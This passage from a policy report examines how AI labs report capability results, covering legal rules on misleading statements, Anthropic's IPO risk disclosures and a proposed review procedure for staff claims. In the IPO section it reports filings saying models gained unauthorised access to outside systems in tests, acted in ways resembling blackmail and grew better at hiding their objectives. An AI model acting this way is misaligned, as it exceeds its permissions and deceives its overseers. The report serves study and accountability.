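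Two of the gaps made models look less capable than they were. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the scores were worrying. With human experts' scores added, it turned out to have beaten the experts on three of the six tests and to have plausibly matched them on the rest. (On one test, the experts had faced a harder version.)

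OpenAI gave o3 an easier, multiple-choice version of a virology test, and it scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. When the test's makers later used their harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably couldn't show the difference, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

These results are a poor guide to current practice. All three reports predate STREAM, and the comparison deliberately covers companies that were already unusually open. Its authors had the impression that reports were getting more detailed over time.

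A checklist like STREAM improves the reports a lab publishes but can't reveal the tests it left out, so labs would also need a registry. Even if every published antidepressant paper had followed a perfect checklist, doctors would still not have known about the 22 unpublished trials.

### Where drug trials are a poor guide

Unlike an approved drug, which remains the same molecule, a model can change within weeks and keep its name. If labs had a year to publish results, many reports would describe models that were no longer available. The sensible deadline for a capability claim is the day the lab makes it, because that is when people act on it.

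Registries also publish their trials' methods, which does not affect patients' chances of recovery, but publishing test questions may well raise a model's score because the questions can end up in its training data. A lab could instead register a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. After retiring the test, the lab would publish the questions so that anyone could check them against the code.

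Some results are too dangerous to publish. STREAM recommends that the lab leave out the sensitive details, show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. This works well for a biology question that names a particular virus, but less well when the existence of a result is itself sensitive. If a lab registers a test of whether Heron 4 can break a certain cipher and then asks to withhold the result, readers will guess that it can. Labs would have to register such tests confidentially, with a government body or an outside evaluator, and request the same secrecy for failures as for successes.

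The most important difference is that no AI regulator holds a complete record of labs' test results. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had given the FDA their results to get approval to sell the drugs, and the agency's reviews were available under freedom-of-information law. AI labs don't need a regulator's approval to sell a model. METR has seen some of Anthropic's unpublished scores, but only by agreement with the company. To repeat the antidepressant study for AI, a researcher would need a list of every test a lab had run on a dozen models, including those it never mentioned publicly.

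## Securities and consumer-protection rules on misleading statements

US law can punish an AI lab for describing its test scores misleadingly, though it doesn't require the lab to publish all of them. Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, and consumer-protection law protects customers. Securities law became more important to frontier labs in 2026, when Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, first sold shares to the public.

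### What makes a statement misleading

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, bars false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bars half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. The rule covers private companies' shares too, so it applies to what OpenAI tells its investors.

A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may or may not happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size, following *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose a lab worth $500 billion sees a 5% chance that a dangerous flaw will force it to withdraw its best model, which would cut the company's value by 40%. The expected loss is $10 billion, or 2% of that value. Courts have no fixed percentage for deciding whether that is material, but the lab's lawyers would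 probably take it seriously.

The speaker must also have intended to deceive or, in most courts, been reckless. A false capability claim can therefore embarrass a lab without coming close to fraud. Kevin Weil's Erdős post probably met neither this requirement nor the materiality requirement. He seems to have misread a colleague's post, and ten old mathematics problems were unlikely to change what anyone would pay for OpenAI shares.

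Rule 10b-5 is also lenient about silence. Under *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), private investors can sue over a statement that misleads by leaving something out, but not over pure silence. The Supreme Court compared the two to a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert, and one who tells them nothing. A lab that never mentions a disappointing test is therefore usually safer than one that describes it selectively.

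Courts also excuse *puffery*, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Heron 4 is an incredible leap" is probably puffery, while "Heron 4 makes half as many errors as Heron 3" is a factual claim that someone could prove false. A lawyer trying to avoid lawsuits may therefore prefer the first sentence, even though an accuracy reviewer should prefer the second.

Statements of opinion fall between praise and statements of fact. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) summarises the ruling on Omnicare's statements to investors. An opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out wrong, but the company can be liable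 if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean.

The Omnicare case concerned section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements companies file before selling shares to the public. Investors suing under that section don't have to prove intent to deceive, as SEC Actions' *Omnicare* points out.

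Suppose a lab writes in such a filing, "We believe Heron 4 cannot help an amateur make a weapon." Investors will assume that somebody tested this. If nobody did, or if the lab's own biologists concluded the opposite, the sentence could mislead investors even if the chief executive sincerely believes it. The lab would not have to disclose every employee's disagreement, because the court accepted that reasonable investors expect some facts to weigh against a stated opinion.

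### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress created a *safe harbour* in 1995, a rule that shields companies from liability for honest forecasts if they meet certain conditions. It covers *forward-looking statements*, which include financial projections and management's plans for its products. The text in the U.S. Code protects a forecast from private lawsuits if it meets either of two main conditions:

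1. The speaker identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result.
2. The person suing cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If the company made the statement, an executive officer must have made or approved it with that knowledge.

An executive on a podcast doesn't have to recite every caution, as long as they say that the statement is a forecast, that results might differ materially, and which public document contains the reasons.

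The cautions have to be specific. Securities Law Blog advises companies to discuss actual developments and avoid general risks that apply to any business. A Paul Weiss commentary explains that the court in *Asher* allowed investors to seek evidence on whether a company's cautions were adequate, unless the cautions had named the risk that came true. Other courts have held that a company cannot warn that something might happen when it already has.

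Under the second condition, a testing team that tells an executive a forecast is unrealistic may create the knowledge that a plaintiff needs to prove, so an executive who never asks is harder to sue. Good cautionary statements reduce this problem, since the first condition doesn't mention what the speaker knew.

The safe harbour also doesn't stop the SEC from suing, and a company loses it for three years after certain fraud convictions or orders. It doesn't require a company to update a forecast, so a lab that learns in March that it can't meet its July target can stay silent.

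Most importantly for labs in 2026, it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A parallel section of the U.S. Code contains the same exclusion.

| Lab | Can it use the 1995 safe harbour? |
|---|---|
| Google, Meta | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes, since going public in June 2026, but not for statements connected with its IPO |
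| Anthropic | Yes, since going public in November 2026, with the same exception |
| OpenAI | No, while it remains private and files no regular reports |

Excluded companies can fall back on an older judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Under it, a forecast isn't misleading if specific enough warnings accompany it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both private and public companies can use the doctrine, though the exact standard varies between courts.

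The law professor Amanda Rose argued in a letter to the SEC that the IPO exclusion prevents nearly all public projections by management and that this harms reasonable investors. The argument for the exclusion is that a company going public has a strong incentive to exaggerate and no record that investors can use to judge its forecasts. Both arguments apply to an AI lab, because its forecasts about future models may be the most valuable information it has, and outsiders can do little to check them.

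### A forecast rewritten

Suppose an executive at a listed lab wants to post, "Heron 4 will be doing a professional mathematician's job by next summer." A version that should qualify for the safe harbour might read:

> This is a forward-looking statement, and actual results could differ materially. We aim for Heron 4, now in training, to solve at least 45 of our 50 unpublished graduate-level problems by July 2027, with ten attempts at each. Heron 3 solved 35. Heron 4 may fall short because its first training run failed and we had to start again, because we have not secured all the computing power we need, and because much of Heron 3's gain came from higher token limits, which may not help Heron 4 as much.

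The first sentence labels the statement as forward-looking. "We aim" turns a prediction into an objective for a product, which the statute clearly covers, but a general prediction about AI and mathematicians might not qualify. The cautions describe problems this lab actually has. The safe harbour does not cover the statements about Heron 3's score and the failed training run, because they concern the past, so those statements have to be true.

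The revised post gives the public a test that the lab can fail, a date and three reasons for doubt, but it omits the more important half of the original claim, because solving 45 graduate-level problems is far from doing a mathematician's job. If the executive sincerely expects AI to replace mathematicians by next summer, people choosing a career would want to know. A cautious lab might also underclaim by promising 45 when its researchers expect 48. Anyone who summarises the post will probably drop the cautions first.

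### How companies control speech

Under the Securities Act, a company planning an IPO generally cannot offer its shares until it has publicly filed a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up demand for the shares. Lawyers call a breach *gun-jumping*. The SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's IPO. Google had to add the full interview to its prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers. This made the company legally responsible for its founders' remarks.

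A company can still announce that it plans to go public, but the announcement can include little else. When Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft filing on 1 June 2026, its notice was two short paragraphs and gave neither the number of shares nor a price. Companies may also continue to publish the factual information they regularly give customers. A system card with measured scores probably fits that exception, but a new forecast about the next model probably doesn't.

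The SEC may loosen these limits. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform because the rules last changed 20 years ago and businesses now communicate very differently, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

A listed company must also have *disclosure controls*, procedures that get important information to the executives who decide what to report. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the company's regular reports and its controls. If a lab's testers find a flaw serious enough to affect sales, their finding should reach the people writing the next report. These controls can serve as an accuracy review for investor filings, but they do little to check an engineer's post about mathematics.

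Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), if a senior official gives investors or analysts material information that isn't public, the company must publish it at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental. In 2012, Reed Hastings, the head of Netflix, posted on his personal Facebook page that viewers had watched more than a billion hours in a month. The SEC investigated but brought no case. It later said companies could release news on social media if they had told investors which accounts they would use.

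In 2024 the betting company DraftKings paid $200,000 after its public relations firm used the DraftKings chief executive's account to post about the company's growth. The post came down within about half an hour, but DraftKings waited a week before releasing the information to the public.

Regulation FD would not have helped readers of the Erdős post. Weil told everyone at once, as the rule requires, but the rule doesn't cover whether the news is true.

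### Elon Musk's posts

The closest precedent for mandatory approval of posts about a company is the SEC's settlement with Elon Musk. On 7 August 2018, he tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." Tesla's shares closed almost 11% higher that day. The SEC sued, alleging that he had not discussed the key terms, including the price, with any possible backer.

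Musk and Tesla settled within days without admitting or denying the allegations. Each paid $20 million, and Musk gave up the company's chairmanship for at least three years. Tesla also had to approve in advance any of his written communications that could contain material information about the company.

That left Musk to decide which tweets might be material. In December 2018 he told *60 Minutes* that nobody was reviewing his tweets, because only those likely to move the share price needed review. When the interviewer asked how Tesla could identify those without reading them all, he conceded there might be some mistakes.

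In February 2019, Elon Musk tweeted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. A few hours later he corrected himself, saying he had meant the yearly rate of production at the end of 2019 and that Tesla still expected to deliver about 400,000 cars. Nobody had approved the first tweet, so the SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. The judge told the two sides to work it out.

In April 2019 they replaced the vague standard with a list of topics. An experienced securities lawyer had to approve Musk's posts about:

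- Tesla's finances and guidance
- possible mergers and joint ventures
- production, sales or delivery figures that Tesla had not already published
- new lines of business
- forecasts that Tesla had not already published
- Tesla's securities, including his own purchases and sales
- regulatory decisions that were not yet public
- other events that Tesla would have to report to the SEC

The list was much easier to apply, but Musk and Tesla still found ways around it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the SEC had written to Tesla about two more unapproved tweets. In one, Musk said he hoped to make about 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2019. In the other, from May 2020, he said Tesla's share price was too high, and it promptly fell. Tesla's lawyers argued that neither tweet needed approval because the first was aspirational and the second was a personal opinion. The SEC accused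 Tesla of abdicating its duties under the court's order.

Musk asked the courts to free him from the agreement, arguing that it violated his right to free speech. A district judge refused in 2022, an appeals court agreed with the judge in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The appeals court found no evidence that the SEC had used the agreement to harass him, and said he couldn't reopen it just because he had changed his mind. Courts have likewise held former CIA officers to restrictions they had signed.

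Investors sued Musk over the 2018 tweets. Before the trial, the judge ruled that some of the statements were untrue and that Musk had been reckless about the truth, but the jury found him not liable.

The arrangement may have prevented some bad tweets, but no public record shows how many posts a lawyer stopped or improved. The known failures happened partly because Musk ran the company that was supposed to control him. An ordinary lab engineer could not ignore a reviewer so easily, though a lab's chief executive might.

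The settlement covers Musk's statements about Tesla, not SpaceX. As a public company, SpaceX is subject to Rule 10b-5, Regulation FD and the rules on disclosure controls, which also apply to Musk's statements about its Grok models when he speaks for the company. A commenter on Hacker News quotes a risk warning, apparently from SpaceX's filing, that his actions and statements could have "a positive or negative impact on our business". Such a warning informs investors of the risk but doesn't give anyone the power to stop him from posting a tweet.

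### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November (McQue, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). OpenAI was at an earlier stage of its own IPO process in September (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026), and Anthropic reached the public markets before OpenAI (Palazzolo, *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, 19 November 2026).

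The safe harbour didn't cover the filing's forecasts, including Anthropic's statement that it had met its research-acceleration threshold because of what it expected from future models. Under section 11, the company was liable for material errors, even honest ones. Directors and the banks selling the shares could defend themselves by showing they had investigated carefully. Unlike most people who check a system card, they therefore had a strong financial reason to ask for evidence.

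Anthropic warned investors about risks at length in its IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that they take up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages.

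In the most widely quoted passage of its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the full sentence and some blunter ones. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and admitted that people had already circumvented its safeguards.

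The rule against presenting past events as hypothetical risks should produce disclosures like Anthropic's. The company told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned it might get worse at measuring how well its models' goals match its own, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives.

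Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The wording supports him, because "Concerns have been raised" is true but leaves investors without knowing who holds these concerns or how seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

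Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for treating harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Ortutay's examples fit this description. Anthropic warned that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, and that this could hurt its business. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. He has an interest in the proposal because he runs a register of AI harms that he would like such a statement to draw on, but his criticism is sound. Investor filings exist to warn investors. Someone worried about a biological attack wants to know how likely one is. That probability matters to shareholders too, but an attack could harm them in worse ways than through their investments.

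### What staff said before the offering

People at Anthropic made alarming statements despite the limits on publicity. When Jacob Coxon quit in September, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10% within the decade, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low. The same month, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

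About seven weeks before the filing, State of AI predicted, largely correctly, that Anthropic would describe extinction as a regulatory, reputational and legal risk. It also argued that a frank filing would help people suing the company, while a mild one would seem to contradict Hubinger. Anthropic avoided an outright contradiction by writing that people inside the company had raised concerns, without saying whether the company agreed.

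Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirized the problem by inventing risk factors. One warned that employees could post freely on social media and might leave if the company stopped them from scaring everyone "on a random Tuesday".

Press accounts of Anthropic's IPO describe tight controls on secrets but no new review of staff posts. *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic limited some banks to four people on the deal and shared its filings through a system that logged every page viewed. These measures would prevent leaks but not catch an exaggerated claim. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees kept quiet on a lawyer's advice.

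Going public could still change what staff learn and say. An employee who knows that an unreleased model is much better than expected might commit insider trading by buying or selling shares before the public finds out. Companies often respond by telling fewer people. *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026) relays a July report by The Information that Anthropic was considering a different approach, which would require all staff to set the timing and amount of their share sales in advance so that they could keep sharing information freely. The company had not yet decided. The plan should help accuracy, because an employee who has seen the test results is less likely to misdescribe them.

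Anthropic also warned investors that "statements by our executives" and the company's policy positions had attracted criticism from influential politicians (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said it might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules or worse treatment in government contracts, but expected to continue speaking out on policy. It also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti).

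### Penalties for false AI claims

The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, have punished companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. The SEC handles claims made to investors, and the FTC handles those made to customers. Lawyers call this "AI washing".

| Agency and date | Who | Claim and problem | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, March 2024 | Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers | Claimed to use AI in ways they did not | $225,000 and $175,000 |
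| SEC, January 2025 | Presto Automation | Said its voice system eliminated human order-taking in restaurants, but most orders needed human help | None |
| SEC, April 2025 | Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate | Accused of raising more than $42 million for "AI" purchases that human contractors completed | None when charged |
| FTC, February 2025 | DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a human one | $193,000 |
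| FTC, April 2025 | accessiBe | Said its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million |
| FTC, August 2025 | Workado | Advertised 98% accuracy at detecting AI text, but a test found 53% | None |

None of these defendants was a frontier lab, and most of the claims were much cruder than a misleading benchmark score. In the Nate case, prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero. The Presto order is the closest to a lab's situation, because Presto had a real system that did part of the job and exaggerated how much the system could do without people.

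The FTC's standard is better suited to capability claims than Rule 10b-5. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. DoNotPay broke this rule by comparing its product with lawyers without any tests to support the comparison. The rule therefore covers much the same statements as the definition of an overclaim. It applies to a lab's advertising, including some employees' posts that promote its products, but usually not to research papers or policy essays.

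### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which also protects some lab whistleblowers, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. Both prohibitions apply whether or not anyone bought a share or a subscription.

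SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely says that a model can't help terrorists but never asked whether anyone had tested it, the statement might not count as reasonable. A lab that checked the evidence first would have a much better defence, so SB 53 is perhaps the strongest legal reason to have an accuracy review.

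The rule covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but only about catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Qualifying incidents include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A false claim about a mathematics benchmark would normally fall outside the rule. A claim about how much AI speeds up research might too, unless it misled people about one of those dangers.

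Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably harm the company far more than the fine.

### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

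The suit faces difficulties. California's main unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry because of harms that have not happened. The leaders' warnings show that they took the danger seriously, but not that their companies broke the law.

Even a failed suit could make lab lawyers more cautious about what executives say. A lawyer might advise an executive to stop giving probabilities of extinction, which could leave the public with a vaguer warning, or to stop discussing the subject, which could leave it with none. False reassurance could violate SB 53 or mislead investors, so a frightened executive would often be safest saying nothing. A listed company must still describe its material risks in its filings, but it can use cautious language like Anthropic's "concerns have been raised".

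## Designing a review for capability claims

A lab that wants its staff to make accurate claims, without frightening them into silence, can choose from many kinds of review. The lightest is to check nothing in advance and correct mistakes quickly, and the heaviest is to let outsiders examine the lab's evidence for months.

### From no review to outside review

Having no review has some advantages. Thomas Bloom corrected the Erdős claim for free, and he knew more about those problems than almost any reviewer OpenAI could have assigned. When outsiders correct mistakes in public, readers learn who tends to make them, and nobody inside the lab gains the power to block an embarrassing truth. But the lab has to correct its mistakes where people will see them. Sherwood News reported that Kevin Weil deleted his post only after researchers at rival labs had commented on it. Someone who read the original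 and never came back might still believe it. A correction attached to the original post would have reached more of the people who saw the claim.

Public correction also depends on outsiders having the evidence. Anyone could look up the Erdős papers, but very few people outside Anthropic could have corrected "not yet by a factor of 2" in August. Others could at best reason from public data. METR's *Notes* page lists a July piece by Thomas Kwa that starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument was useful evidence, but it concerned individual productivity rather than the pace of AI progress.

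A checklist for authors is the next lightest option. The author knows the evidence best, answering takes a few minutes, and nobody else gets a veto. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered when METR evaluated GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

METR's experience suggests what a checklist for public statements should cover. After its 2025 trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, it had to choose a title for the main graph. METR (2025) explains that "Developers Overestimate Speedup" had stronger evidence behind it and probably applied more widely. But that title would have played down the slowdown METR had measured, which was in some tension with its earlier findings of rapid progress. METR expected many people to see only the graph, so it started from "AI Slows Down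 Developers" and added as much context as it could fit into the title and subtitle.

METR chose some of that context because readers had misunderstood an earlier result. It had measured the length of software tasks that AI could complete, and many readers thought the result covered tasks of every kind. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished that the blog post had been clearer. It now tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper, because someone with less knowledge will write the short version if METR doesn't. Lab staff could likewise draft the sentence that people will repeat and check it most carefully. This doesn't prevent every misunderstanding, and in January 2026 Kwa was still answering misinterpretations of the work on task length.

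The main weakness of a checklist is that authors who are wrong usually don't know it. If a form had asked Weil whether the ten problems were unsolved, he would have ticked "yes".

A second technical reader doesn't start with the author's assumptions and may know better what a score means in practice. For example, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. An author might honestly write that a model "fixed" 70% of the bugs, but a reader who knew METR's result would suggest writing that the model's changes passed the tests for 70% of them.

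A review panel makes sense for a risk report but very little sense for a post. Some claims need more than one kind of expertise. To judge whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, for example, a lab might want a biologist, a specialist in elicitation and someone who knows the relevant law. A panel can also stand up to a chief executive more easily than a single engineer can. But its members have to find time to meet, and they will agree most easily on wording so mild that it tells readers little.

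Outside reviewers can examine confidential evidence and have less to gain from a flattering answer, but they aren't fully independent. In its study of four companies in spring 2026, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before that company approved the release of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but any evaluator that a lab can dismiss has a reason to avoid offending the lab.

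Giving outsiders access also creates another place where someone could steal a lab's secrets. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Labs are nevertheless expanding outside review. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

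Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that checking the labs' claims is the right priority, because she argues that what companies say about losing control of AI is too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather companies and outside investigators produced much more evidence and published as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could draw their own conclusions. Publication would also help people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Her criticism applies to internal review too when a claim is as vague as "our models are safe", since a reviewer can do little except ask what it means, but it applies much less to a specific claim such as "solved 35 of 50".

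METR has been asking labs to disclose more for some time. Its home page features a proposal for telling the public more about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and in June 2025 METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to an AI-written summary by PulseAugur, the 2025 piece suggested that developers share more about their training and the capabilities of unreleased models. Sensitive details could go to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. METR acknowledged that such disclosure might discourage developers from looking for risks, since a lab that never runs a test has no bad result to report. Reviewers can reduce this incentive a little by refusing to approve the claim "we have seen no sign of this ability" until they know how hard the lab looked for it.

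### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a lab's staff publish 500 posts a week and 2% of them are seriously wrong. A reviewer checks every post, catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly holds up 5% of the rest. The reviewer stops eight of the ten wrong posts but also delays about 25 of the 490 sound ones, so about three out of four held posts are sound.

This may still be worthwhile if a wrong post does enough harm. If delaying one sound post counts as 1 unit of harm and the effort of reading any post counts as 0.1, then each week reading adds up to 50 units and delays to about 25, for a total of about 75. Review stops eight wrong posts in that week, so it is worthwhile if a wrong post does more than about nine times as much harm as a delay. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

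| Share of posts seriously wrong | Wrong posts stopped | Wrong posts missed | Sound posts delayed | Review pays if a wrong post is worse than this many delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 25 | 94 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 37 |
| 2% | 8 | 2 | 25 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 23 | 2 |

The downside of review hardly changes from row to row, because most posts are sound in every case. The benefit depends almost entirely on how many mistakes there are to catch, so a lab should review the posts most likely to be wrong.

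Suppose 100 of the 500 posts make definite claims about what a model did, and eight of the ten wrong posts are among them. A reviewer who checked only those 100 would stop about six wrong posts and delay about five sound ones. These checks would be worthwhile if a wrong post did more than about twice as much harm as a delay. The other 400 posts would contain only two wrong ones, so checking them would be worthwhile only if a wrong post did 37 times as much harm as a delay.

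Reading all 500 posts at ten minutes each would keep two people busy full time, while reading 100 would take about 17 hours. By comparison, METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 working hours, based on staffing reported by Bot Mutiny. Outside reviews can be smaller. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, called theirs "relatively lightweight".

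All the figures for posts are invented, and no lab has published its real error rate. The figures also leave out posts that people never write. If the prospect of review deterred staff from writing one in 20 of their sound posts, the public would lose about 25 a week, as many as the reviewer delays. Since delayed posts still appear eventually, losing posts altogether could easily do more harm than everything in the table. The best protection is to exempt most speech from review and give quick answers about the rest.

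### A tiered procedure

The following procedure is this report's own construction, and no lab is known to use it. It begins by sorting statements.

| Statement | Who checks it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, policy views, criticism of the lab, general warnings about AI, and exact quotations of claims that have already passed | Nobody | None |
| A measured result, a "first" or a forecast about the lab's models | One technical reader | Four working hours |
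| A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or any claim about an unreleased model or the pace of the lab's research | Two technical readers, one from another team | Two working days |
| The main conclusions of a system card or risk report | A panel, and an outside evaluator if the lab has one | Two weeks |

A claim in the second row moves to the third if an executive makes it, because people will take it as the company's word. The same applies if it will appear in an advertisement or an investor filing. Reports to regulators, and posts about pay or working conditions, never enter the procedure. The rest of it works as follows:

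1. The author attaches the evidence. A measured result needs the test logs, a "first" needs a literature search, and a claim of absence needs a record of how hard the testers tried. A forecast needs a date and a result that would prove it wrong. An author who has only an impression can say so in the post.
2. A technical reader outside marketing writes down what an ordinary person would believe after reading the statement, and checks whether the evidence supports that belief.
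3. The reader compares the public wording with the lab's internal estimate, and objects if the wording is noticeably stronger or weaker.
4. If nobody has objected in writing by the deadline, the author may publish.
5. The lab logs every objection and every later correction, and publishes the totals.

The communications team could take control of a review like this by choosing the readers or by asking them to fix the "tone". The readers should therefore report to someone in research or safety, and object only when a claim would lead people to believe something false. Someone should also investigate if the log records 50 objections to claims that made the lab look bad and two to claims that made it look good.

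Only the comparison with the internal estimate catches underclaims. The reader must know the estimate to make it, which some labs will dislike. If the exact figure must stay secret, the author can use vaguer wording, as long as it isn't biased in either direction. For a private estimate of 1.97, "roughly two" and "somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5" are both acceptable, while "less than two" is biased towards safety. Unreported results are harder to catch because nobody submits them for review. Every few months, the readers could compare the lab's list of completed tests with what it has published and ask about the gaps.

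If the reviewer objects to a personal post, the author can still publish it, and the log records the disagreement. For a statement in the company's name, the responsible executive has to answer the objection in writing before release. Nobody can restart the review period, as the White House in effect did with John Bolton's book.

A delay of even four hours can matter when two labs release proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. A lab in that position could post the proof at once to keep its claim to priority, with a note telling readers that it is still checking whether anyone had already solved the problem. The labs could also agree on similar deadlines, so that careful labs lose less by waiting.

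Secrecy review needs different people and rules from accuracy review. A secret can't be taken back after release, so a missed deadline should not release one automatically. If one person did both jobs, they could block an embarrassing claim by calling it confidential. The secrecy reviewer should go first and name the type of secret each cut protects. The accuracy reader then checks what is left, because a cut can make a true statement misleading. METR and Anthropic divided the work similarly in November, when Anthropic decided what to redact and METR told readers how much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

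The log would eventually supply the actual numbers for the calculation above. If readers check 1,000 claims and find almost nothing wrong, the lab should probably check fewer.

### Four statements

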